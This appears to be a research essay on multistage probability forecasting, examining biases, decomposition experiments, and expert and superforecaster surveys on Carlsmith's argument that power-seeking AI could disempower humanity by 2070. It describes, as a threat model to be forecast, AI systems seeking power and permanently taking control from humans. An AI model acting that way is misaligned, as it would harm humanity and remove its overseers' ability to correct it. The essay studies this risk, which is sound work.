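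This would make a product too low even if the forecaster tried to condition. In the earlier example of sound and unsound drug candidates, the correct conditional probabilities were 50%, 68% and 76.5%, which multiply to 26%. Someone who revises only half as far as they should will give 50%, 59% and 63%. The product is then 19%, which is closer than the 12.5% from not revising at all but still too low. People in those studies at least saw the data and didn't have to imagine it.

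### How the question divides the possibilities

How a question divides up the possibilities also affects the answer. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split among the events the question lists. They call this partition dependence. They think this happens because people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

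Someone who wonders whether Sunday will be the hottest day next week may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start at 50%. Someone who wonders which day will be the hottest may think of seven and start at 14%. The wording can therefore change the estimate, even though the probability that Sunday will be the hottest is the same in both cases. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, supports this effect but found that it depends more on context than expected. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the effect even when people gave a range instead of a single number.

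*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a judged probability as a weighted combination of the evidence for an event and a prior belief that splits probability equally among the listed events. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of a disaster and the forecaster puts 20% of the weight on the equal split. If the question is whether the disaster will happen, the forecaster will answer 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. If the disaster is one of ten futures on a list, the forecaster will answer 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10%, or 6%.

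Each stage in a multistage estimate is normally a yes-or-no question, so the equal split is 50%. With the same 20% weight, a stage whose probability should be 95% gets 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. The noise model with d at 10% gave the same number, and the two formulas are identical for any yes-or-no question if the weight on the equal split is 2d. A habit of starting at 50% could therefore lead a forecaster to the same error as a faulty memory.

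Splitting the question into more stages makes this worse, because each new stage brings another pull towards 50%.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain how the detail in a description affects people's probability judgments. They found that people judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" more probable than death from "natural causes", although the two are the same. Naming the causes brings to mind possibilities that people would otherwise overlook. Physicians at Stanford made similar errors when they judged a hypothetical patient.

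To rule out the possibility that people take a detailed list as a hint that its items are likely, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. A digit from their own telephone number could not be a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

The noise model produces the same pattern. If an event is divided into n mutually exclusive possibilities, the estimates for the parts add up to (n − 1) × d more than the estimate for the whole. With six possibilities and d at 5%, the excess is 25 percentage points.

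So listing many ways an event could happen tends to raise people's estimates of its probability, while listing many steps it requires tends to lower them.

Perhaps the 1982 forecasters who gave 0.14% hadn't thought of anything that might cause a break in relations, and the invasion of Poland gave the other group a cause. If so, the inconsistency came partly from a low estimate for the suspension alone, and not only from a high estimate for the full story. Experiments of this sort show that the two answers can't both be right, but not which one is further from the truth.

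The effect of listing more possibilities isn't universal either. Macchi and colleagues (1999) asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers added up to less than 100%.

### Ever more steps towards intelligent life

Project Cyclops, a 1971 NASA study on how to search for signals from other civilisations, warns about adding steps. It describes the path to a technological civilisation on Earth as a series of steps, each with a probability below 100%. A closer look reveals more steps, many of which seem nearly independent. The product of the probabilities then approaches zero, and one is tempted to conclude that intelligent life almost certainly exists nowhere else.

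Suppose a biologist lists ten steps in an argument about life on other planets and gives each a 90% chance, so the product is 35%. A colleague then divides each step into five smaller ones. Each of the 50 new steps needs a probability of about 97.9% to keep the product the same. If the colleague instead gives each one 90%, because that already seems quite high, the product falls to 0.5% without any new evidence.

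The Cyclops report itself said the problem was that the argument left out other routes to the same outcome. It compared the argument to an old proof that nobody should exist. Your parents had to meet, as did their parents and everyone before them, and then one particular combination of chromosomes had to occur out of 2^46, or about 70 trillion. Multiplying these probabilities gives almost zero for every person alive. But if other couples had met, there would still have been a generation of different people.

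The arithmetic in that proof is correct. Its steps describe one particular person, so the tiny product is a reasonable estimate of how likely that person was to exist. It is wrong only if treated as the chance that any people would exist. A list of steps towards intelligent life can lead to the same mistake if the extra steps describe how things went on Earth rather than what has to happen anywhere for intelligent life to arise.

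A forecaster can check for this by asking, for each step, whether the outcome could still happen without it, but still won't know how much the other routes add to its probability. In 1971, nobody could rule out that some step towards life was nearly impossible and had no substitute.

### When splitting a question improved accuracy

Researchers have also compared the two methods directly by giving some people a whole question and others the same question in parts. Most of this work concerns quantities rather than probabilities. For instance, a person might estimate the number of car accidents each year by estimating the number of drivers and the share who have an accident, then multiplying the two.

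Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, divided 151 people into two groups, one of which answered questions in parts. That group did better, especially on questions about which people knew little.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting a question into parts helps only in certain cases. They gave ten questions to 280 people and randomly assigned them to answer either directly or in parts. The table shows the factor by which a typical answer was off. A factor of 2 means the answer was twice or half the true value.

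| Question | Correct answer | Answered directly | Answered in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
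| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting a question into parts improved estimates for five of the six large numbers and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold, with a huge gain for car accidents and a small one for shoes. By the same calculation, errors on the small numbers were typically about one and a half times as large when people answered in parts.

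Their reanalysis of earlier experiments found a similar pattern. Splitting reduced the error on all nine questions about large and unfamiliar numbers. On five questions with smaller numbers and more agreement among respondents, it raised the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

People are bad at judging very large numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that the 1975 paper misprinted the number of cards a radio station had received about chewing gum as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other researchers repeated the figure, apparently without anyone questioning it. Splitting a question can replace such a number with smaller ones that people can judge sensibly.

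Splitting an estimate into parts works only if the parts are easier to estimate. On the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the total, so splitting gave them several hard questions instead of one. The errors in the parts also have to be fairly unrelated. If two parts are each 20% too high, the product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

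Splitting a question into parts didn't make people much better at judging their own accuracy. Those who answered directly thought they had a 39% chance of being within 10% of the truth, but they were that close only 11% of the time. Those who answered in parts thought they had a 33% chance and were that close 9% of the time.

These results may not fully apply to probabilities, because MacGregor and Armstrong tested only large quantities. They do mention that extreme numbers can also be very small, such as the 1-in-100-million chance that an American will die of botulism next year. If the pattern carries over, splitting should help most with very unlikely outcomes, where people have no feeling for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. The noise model implies the same for a different reason. Neither the experiments nor the model offers much support for splitting an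 outcome whose probability may well be 30% or 70%, unless the forecaster knows more about the stages than about the whole.

MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a test for deciding whether to break a question into parts, which forecasters could adapt. A small group of people first estimates both the total and each part. If the totals calculated from the parts vary more from person to person than the direct estimates, it is better to estimate the total directly.

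## Surveys of experts and forecasters on the stages of AI catastrophe

MacGregor and Armstrong's test requires people to estimate both the parts of a question and the whole. A few groups have done this for AI catastrophe, all starting from Carlsmith's six premises. Their answers date from 2021 to 2023, so they are a poor guide to what to believe about AI now. But they show how people assign probabilities to a list of stages, whether their overall estimates match the product of their estimates for each stage, and how much the result depends on the method used to combine their answers.

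### Carlsmith's own numbers

In 2021, Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI systems that plan are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
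| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Practically all of humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates, for premises 3 and 5, lower the total the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them. On premise 5, Carlsmith pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the loss of all human power.

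Carlsmith raised the total to above 10% in May 2022 but gave no new figures for the stages. Raising only premises 3 and 5, from 40% to 60% each, would have been enough, since it makes the product 11.6%.

Besides the difficulty of imagining that earlier premises came true, Carlsmith worried that people's reluctance to give very high probabilities would make the overall probability depend on the number of premises. As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of things going well, and tried to keep the probabilities consistent across versions. This can catch contradictions, but someone who is too optimistic in every version will still be consistent. Carlsmith also noted that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

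The total is a lower bound because it excludes risk outside the six premises. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carlsmith argued that almost any AI takeover would involve premises 4 to 6, so the total mainly misses takeovers in which premise 2 or 3 is false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith thought such cases might add a percentage point or two to the 5%, which is small compared with Carlsmith's uncertainty range of 0.1% to 40%.

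One critic in the same discussion objected that 5% means being 95% confident that no such catastrophe will happen. The critic argued that if the catastrophe is coming, a long and careful study shouldn't end with that much confidence in the opposite, so the method must be at fault. But the same reasoning would also reject sound estimates. Someone can study a fair die carefully and still be 83% confident that the next roll won't be a six, even if it turns out to be one. Another commenter, with forecasting experience, said that good forecasters often split questions this way because people overestimate the chance that an early warning sign will lead to something dramatic. However, the longest chain this commenter remembered using had four stages.

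### The twelve reviewers

Twelve people reviewed the report, most of them philosophers or researchers on AI risk, and Carlsmith put their numbers in a public spreadsheet. The table shows the ten reviewers who gave exact figures for at least five of the six questions in the original form. The products were calculated from those answers for this report.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
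|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
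| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |

Of the other two, Nate Soares, who thinks forecasters should split survival into stages instead of catastrophe, used three stages with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. Those multiply to 77%, and Soares put the total above that. The second anonymous reviewer skipped premise 3, gave mostly upper or lower limits for the other premises, and put the total below 0.001%.

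Nearly all the totals match the products to within a percentage point. This is weak evidence for the method, because most of the reviewers probably got their totals by multiplying. The match would be stronger evidence if they had written down their totals first.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, is the clear exception. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but his total was 65%. One possible reason is that catastrophe can also happen in ways the six premises don't cover. But Kokotajlo gave a 23% chance that nobody could build the relevant systems by 2070, which leaves about 33% for futures in which they are feasible but a later premise is false. To explain the whole gap, catastrophe would have to happen in nearly two-thirds of those futures.

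Kokotajlo probably also thought that some of the stage figures were too low. The spreadsheet's summary of the review mentions worries about the multiple-stage fallacy and an argument for giving some weight to more pessimistic people. Someone with this view could raise the stage figures, but it is hard to say which ones, and adjusting the total is easier.

Eli Lifland, another forecaster, gave 30% for Carlsmith's argument, which is exactly the product of the stage probabilities, and separately gave 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. The routes that Carlsmith left out therefore raise Lifland's estimate by between a sixth and a third.

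### Averaging the stages or averaging the people

Carlsmith and nine of the reviewers gave all six numbers. Averaging the ten people's answers to each question and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%, whereas multiplying each person's six answers and then averaging the ten products gives 10.6%. Both figures are new calculations that do not appear in the spreadsheet.

The second figure is higher because of the covariance in the answers: people who gave high numbers for one premise tended to give high numbers for others. One way to see the effect is to suppose that one of the ten people is right about everything, but nobody knows which. At first, each person has a 10% chance of being the right one. If premise 1 comes true, that is evidence for those who thought it likely, so their share goes up. After each premise, the averages should give more weight to the people whose forecasts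 have done well:

| Premise | Average with equal weights | Average weighted by success so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 69% | 66% |
| 3 | 51% | 59% |
| 4 | 58% | 66% |
| 5 | 52% | 71% |
| 6 | 85% | 94% |
| Product | 5.6% | 10.6% |

After four premises have come true, Kokotajlo's share of the weight has grown from 10% to 29% and Lifland's to 25%. David Thorstad, who gave premise 3 a 0.1% chance, has almost no weight left. The average for premise 5 therefore rises from 52% to 71%, even though no individual estimate has changed.

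Premise 2 instead falls slightly, from 69% to 66%, because those who thought powerful systems were likely to be feasible by 2070 were a little more doubtful about the incentives to build them.

The 5.6% would make sense if each person's errors on different premises were unrelated, so that Kokotajlo might be right about premise 3 and Thorstad about premise 5, and the 10.6% if one person's whole outlook were correct. The truth is presumably in between, but the second assumption seems more realistic for a group whose members disagree because of their general views.

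Neither number is a very reliable forecast, because both depend heavily on who happened to write a review. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for 70% of the 10.6%. Without Kokotajlo, the average of the products would be 6.9% and the product of the averages 4.2%, so the two methods would still give different results.

### What the reviewers' correlations mean

Aron T made the table of correlations in *Multiple stages of fallacy* from the same spreadsheet. The table compares the reviewers' answers as log odds, a scale on which going from 1% to 2% is about as big a step as going from 50% to 67%. Aron T left out the second anonymous reviewer and filled in separate figures for the stages that Soares had combined.

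Aron T identified two pairs of stages whose estimates seemed correlated. Reviewers who thought safe systems would be much harder to build (premise 3) also tended to think that power-seeking would lead to complete human disempowerment (premise 5). Aron T explains that people who expect sudden jumps in AI capabilities will give both premises high probabilities. The other pair was incentives (premise 2) and serious damage (premise 4), where both estimates could reflect a belief that society gives in to strong incentives.

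A simpler calculation, using plain percentages from the ten people with complete answers, supports both observations. The correlation between premises 3 and 5 is 0.91, or 0.87 without Thorstad's extreme answers. The correlation between premises 2 and 4 is 0.63. Twelve of the 15 pairs of premises are positively correlated.

The signs of the 15 correlations aren't independent, because they all come from the same ten people, and if premise 3 correlates positively with both premise 4 and premise 5, then premises 4 and 5 will usually correlate positively with each other. The chance of 12 or more positives therefore can't be calculated by treating each sign as a separate fair coin toss, which would put it below 2%. Aron T gives the same reason for distrusting the significance test in the post.

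A correlation of 0.91 means that reviewers who gave a high probability for premise 3 also tended to give a high probability for premise 5 *assuming that premise 3 is true*. Even with a thousand reviewers, this wouldn't show that the events are linked, because each reviewer could still believe that the truth of premise 3 makes no difference to premise 5. Conversely, all ten reviewers could believe that premise 5 is likely if premise 3 is true and almost impossible if it is false, but if they all gave identical answers, there would be no correlation to measure.

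To show how strongly they think two stages are linked, survey respondents have to give the probability of the later stage twice, once assuming that the earlier stage happened and once assuming that it didn't. Carlsmith's questions cover only the first case. The answers are the right probabilities to multiply, but they can't show whether a reviewer adjusted enough for the earlier stage having happened.

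The correlation between reviewers may also reflect what they have read. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. The causation could run in either direction, since people who aren't worried have less reason to read about the subject. In either case, familiarity could raise or lower a person's answers to several questions at once, even if the events are unrelated.

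### The superforecasters

Carlsmith's reviewers were mostly people with an interest in AI risk. To get a different view, Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, agreed to pay $231,000 to Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten with expertise in AI and eleven without, answered the six questions separately in September 2022. They then discussed the questions as a team on an online platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could update their answers in a final round in May 2023.

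| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median superforecaster, 2022 | Median superforecaster, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4 | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6 | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The final group was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. Their figures for the first three multiply to 42%, double Carlsmith's 21%, while those for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought it fairly likely that companies would be able to build powerful systems, would want to, and would find safe ones much harder to make, but they expected people to contain the damage.

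Carlsmith didn't change the estimate much in response. Carlsmith didn't find the written reviews very persuasive, wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, and saw premise 6 as largely a question of ethics. The last point seems fair, because whether a world could still be good after AI systems have taken all power from humans depends partly on what is valuable, and a good record of forecasting elections and wars is little help in judging that.

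The 2023 medians for the stages multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the stated total of 1%, which is consistent with the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2022 the mismatch went the other way, with the medians multiplying to 0.9%, three times the median total of 0.3%.

The product of the median stage probabilities can be higher or lower than the median total, even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three forecasters give two stages probabilities of 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each stage is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. The individual products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. If the forecasters instead answer 80% and 10%, 10% and 80%, and 80% and 80%, the medians multiply to 64%, while the median total is 8%. The gap between 0.2% and 1% therefore isn't evidence that the superforecasters distrusted the products of their own stage estimates.

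The survey also included a question on the multiple-stage fallacy. After explaining the worry, it asked whether the forecaster's product differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The numbers from 2022 are a partial answer. Four of the 21 forecasters gave incomplete, averaged or ambiguous answers that don't allow a comparison. Of the other 17, 13 gave totals that match their products, allowing for rounding. Three gave a higher total and one a lower total:

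| | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The two largest gaps seem to come from misreading the questions rather than from a considered correction. AI expert 4 gave premise 5 a probability of 5%, premise 6 a probability of 6%, and the whole argument 5%. If the answers for premises 5 and 6 were conditional, the whole argument could have a probability of at most 5% × 6% = 0.3%. The answers make sense if the expert stopped assuming that the earlier premises were true and judged the later ones by themselves. AI expert 9's answers of 15%, 10% and 15% follow the same pattern. If this reading is right, two of 17 skilled forecasters gave the wrong kind of probability even though the questions spelled out the conditions.

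The superforecasters' answers varied by person much as the reviewers' did. For the 20 who gave a number for every premise, multiplying each person's numbers and then averaging the products gives 1.5%, while averaging the numbers for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 0.9%. More than half of the 1.5% comes from non-expert 6.

In a later part of the project, the superforecasters answered a more direct question: if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what humans can do, exists by 2070, how likely is humanity to go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it lost control of AGI? Their median answer was 6%.

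That is six times the 1% for Carlsmith's argument, but the two questions differ. The 6% is conditional on AGI arriving, while the 1% includes the chance that the relevant systems aren't feasible. The 6% also covers an extra 130 years and requires only a loss of control, not strong incentives or a trillion dollars of earlier damage.

Rough arithmetic removes some of these differences. The group gave premise 1 an 80% chance, so a total of 1% implies about 1.3% if the systems are feasible by 2070, which is still less than a quarter of 6%. The 6% can also be adjusted down. The group gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070, and 40% of 6% is 2.4%. The extra years and extra routes could easily account for the rest. The direct question therefore gives no clear evidence that splitting the argument into stages made the forecasters' answers too low, and no reassurance that it didn't.

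### Bates and the 1.6% estimate

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that people who think about AI risk overestimate it because they ignore how uncertain each stage is. Bates surveyed 42 readers of websites where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates asked questions close to Carlsmith's, but assumed that AGI would be invented, set no 2070 deadline, and included a separate stage to exclude catastrophes that people use AI to cause on purpose.

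Bates asked for the total as well as the stages, which makes this survey a useful test:

| | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
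| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the stages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Total when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The products are about a fifth to a quarter lower than the direct answers. Critics of multistage estimates would predict this gap, but it is small compared with the differences between people. Some of it may also come from combining 42 people's answers, or from routes to catastrophe outside the six stages. Bates took the two results as roughly consistent. The experts were more worried almost entirely because of the fifth stage, where they thought humans had much less chance of stopping a misbehaving AI.

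So far, nothing in the survey suggests a risk of 1.6%. Bates got that figure by simulation, with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations if there should be so many. The method has three steps:

1. For each stage, pick one respondent's answer at random. The six answers usually come from different people.
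2. Multiply them to get one possible value for the risk.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and look at how the results are spread.

The results are lopsided because the product of the stages can't be higher than the lowest answer. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%, but if one of them falls to 10% and another rises to 100%, the product is only 1.3%. Just over half of Bates's simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% of them gave a risk of at least 50%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across all the simulations, converted back to a probability. The odds are the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of no catastrophe, and the geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product.

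Two separate choices bring the figure down, and Bates gave the numbers needed to tell them apart in a reply to a comment on the essay:

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn from different people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing answers from different people lowers the ordinary average from 17.3% to 9.6%. Averaging each stage before multiplying has the same effect, and gave 5.6% instead of 10.6% for Carlsmith and the nine reviewers. Mixing treats a person's answer to one stage as unrelated to their answers to the others, and Bates admits that the method is very sensitive to this assumption. The respondents' answers were more correlated than chance would produce, though Bates found that most of this correlation was among the stages about building safe systems.

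The choice of average matters far more, lowering the figure from 9.6% to 1.6% with mixed answers and from 17.3% to 2.3% without mixing. So Bates would have had a low headline figure even with a perfect treatment of correlation.

Several commenters objected that a probability of a probability is just a probability. If someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a candidate's chances are 70%, and a 60% chance that they are 45%, then the candidate's overall chance is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45%, or 55%. The same person can't also give a different overall chance because of how the possibilities are spread.

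This is a serious problem for Bates's results. The simulations gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%.

The geometric mean of odds is a respectable way to combine forecasts from people who have looked at the same question. Its defenders say it has done better than the ordinary average in large comparisons of forecasts. It also treats 1% and 99% symmetrically, since their odds of 1/99 and 99 combine to 1, or 50%. But it gives the wrong answer for someone who is unsure which of several worlds they live in. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the overall probability of catastrophe is 25.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%, and anyone who offered bets at that price would lose money on average.

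The method works for the Fermi paradox because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to know the chance of finding no alien civilisations, and the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to that. If a coin toss decided whether the universe had ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of finding none. With AI, people want to know the chance of catastrophe, which is exactly what you get by averaging the probability of catastrophe over possible worlds.

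Bates made a good but narrower point in reply, that learning what a risk depends on can change the best plan even if the overall probability stays the same. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The owner then learns that a bad electrician called Smith wired some of the houses in the area, and that those houses have a 50% chance while the rest have 1%. Until the owner finds out who wired the house, the chance of a fire is still 10%. But instead of buying expensive insurance for a medium risk, the owner should now find out whether Smith did the wiring, then replace it if he did or stop worrying if he didn't.

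Similarly, the spread of Bates's results is a reason to study the stages that separate high-risk worlds from low-risk ones. Bates singles out whether humans could stop an AI that was trying to take power. Using a multistage estimate this way is sensible and doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

### Asking for conditional forecasts

More recent surveys have collected conditional forecasts in other forms. In a study by METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold, then estimated it again supposing that AI systems had passed certain tests. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert would put the chance at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%. Both estimates were higher than the groups' starting estimates, and they were closer together.

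Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, would hardly have changed their minds. Many of them already expected AI to reach the top of that test by 2027. This follows from the definition of conditional probability. Since A and B together can't be more likely than B alone:

P(B given A) ≤ P(B) / P(A)

Learning that an early stage happened can raise the probability of a later stage by a factor of at most 1.05 if the forecaster gave the early stage a 95% chance, and by a factor of up to five if they gave it 20%. Failing to update could therefore do the most harm to estimates for stages that follow ones the forecaster considers unlikely. Carlsmith gave premise 1 a 65% chance, so assuming it is true can raise the probability of any later premise by a factor of at most about 1.5. For a premise with a 40% chance, the limit is 2.5.

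The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses conditional forecasts to compare whole scenarios. Experts and superforecasters surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026 judged that an AI-driven event causing major harm was more likely than not by 2050. For many questions, they also made forecasts under particular scenarios for how fast AI would progress, which lets the researchers estimate how much rapid progress adds to the risk.

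If the scenarios cover every possibility and don't overlap, multiplying along each one and adding the results gives the total probability, not just a lower bound. Suppose rapid progress has a 20% chance and would bring a 30% risk of some disaster, while slower progress would bring a 5% risk. The total is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. Counting only the rapid-progress scenario would give 6%. But each branch needs its own conditional probability, and a survey with six yes-or-no premises would need up to 64 branches to cover every combination. Most people would give up long before finishing, so a forecaster has to choose a few branches to ask about separately.

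## Splitting survival instead of catastrophe, and safeguards that fail together

Carlsmith's six premises, and the surveys based on them, split catastrophe into stages. A forecaster could equally split survival into stages, by listing everything that has to go right. Six stages at 50% each multiply to 1.6%, which is the chance of catastrophe under the first split and the chance of survival under the second. Someone who gives middling numbers will therefore get a low probability for whichever outcome they split.

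Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, makes this criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* If every premise were given 50%, Carlsmith's six premises would yield 1.6%, and a version with three would yield 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it comes mostly from the number of premises. This remains a suspicion, because Carlsmith's figures ranged from 40% to 95% and many reasonable estimates lie between 1.6% and 12.5%.

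### What survival requires

Soares gets his own 77% by multiplying his probabilities for the three premises of the shorter version: 85% that powerful AI systems become feasible by 2070, 95% that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 95% that the dangerous ones take power from humans on the scale of an existential catastrophe.

As a check, Soares made quick guesses for the six premises: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe rose from 23% to 31% only because the argument had more parts. For example, Soares gave 95% to serious damage and another 95% to the loss of human power in the longer version, but a single 95% to both in the shorter one. Soares took the gap as a sign that even a critic of multistage estimates sets the later stages too low.

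Soares thinks the conditional probabilities late in a list should be so close to 100% that splitting the stages further can't lower the overall probability by much. He doubts that many AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, which would make the fourth and fifth premises nearly the same event. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. The coronavirus pandemic did about ten trillion dollars of damage, and he predicted that it wouldn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

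Carlsmith found the comparison with virus research fairly compelling, but pointed out that people reacted strongly to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He was already considering revising the fifth premise to reflect a stronger link with the fourth.

Soares thinks that Carlsmith's restatement of the argument in terms of things going well doesn't help with the number of stages. If catastrophe requires six premises to be true, survival requires only one of them to be false, and with even odds on each premise the chance of that is 63 in 64. A real test needs a list of things that must *all* go right. Soares gives an example with made-up numbers:

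- Humanity has at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
- The technical problem of making AI safe is pretty easy (75%).
- AI researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently (60%).

The product is a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that this depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions. Researchers might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years, for example. Suppose humanity certainly survives if all three conditions hold, and has a 20% chance if any of them fails. The total chance is then 22.5% + 0.2 × 77.5%, or 38%. If the 20% is raised to 50%, the total is 61%. So a list of requirements for survival can leave out other routes just as easily as a list of steps to catastrophe can.

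Carlsmith thinks some claims really do have many parts, such as the prediction that lightning will strike you next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. But if a single fact drives several stages, Carlsmith would make that fact a separate stage. In Silver's forecast, that stage would be whether Trump was a really effective campaigner, with a separate allowance for the chance that he won without being one.

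For AI, Carlsmith's main candidates for such a fact are a fast takeoff, general incompetence in society's response, and Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. Carlsmith sees no direct link between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon AI arrives or how well society responds. These stages are connected mainly because evidence about one is also evidence about whose outlook to trust.

Carlsmith therefore suggests an argument with only two stages, whether human-level AI arrives by 2070 and whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what follows. Someone who gives the first 65% and the second 20%, and takes "right" to mean that catastrophe is nearly certain, gets about a 13% chance of catastrophe, plus whatever risk remains if Yudkowsky and his colleagues are wrong. This avoids asking the forecaster for the same general belief six times, but the forecaster must choose the 20%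 with very little to base it on.

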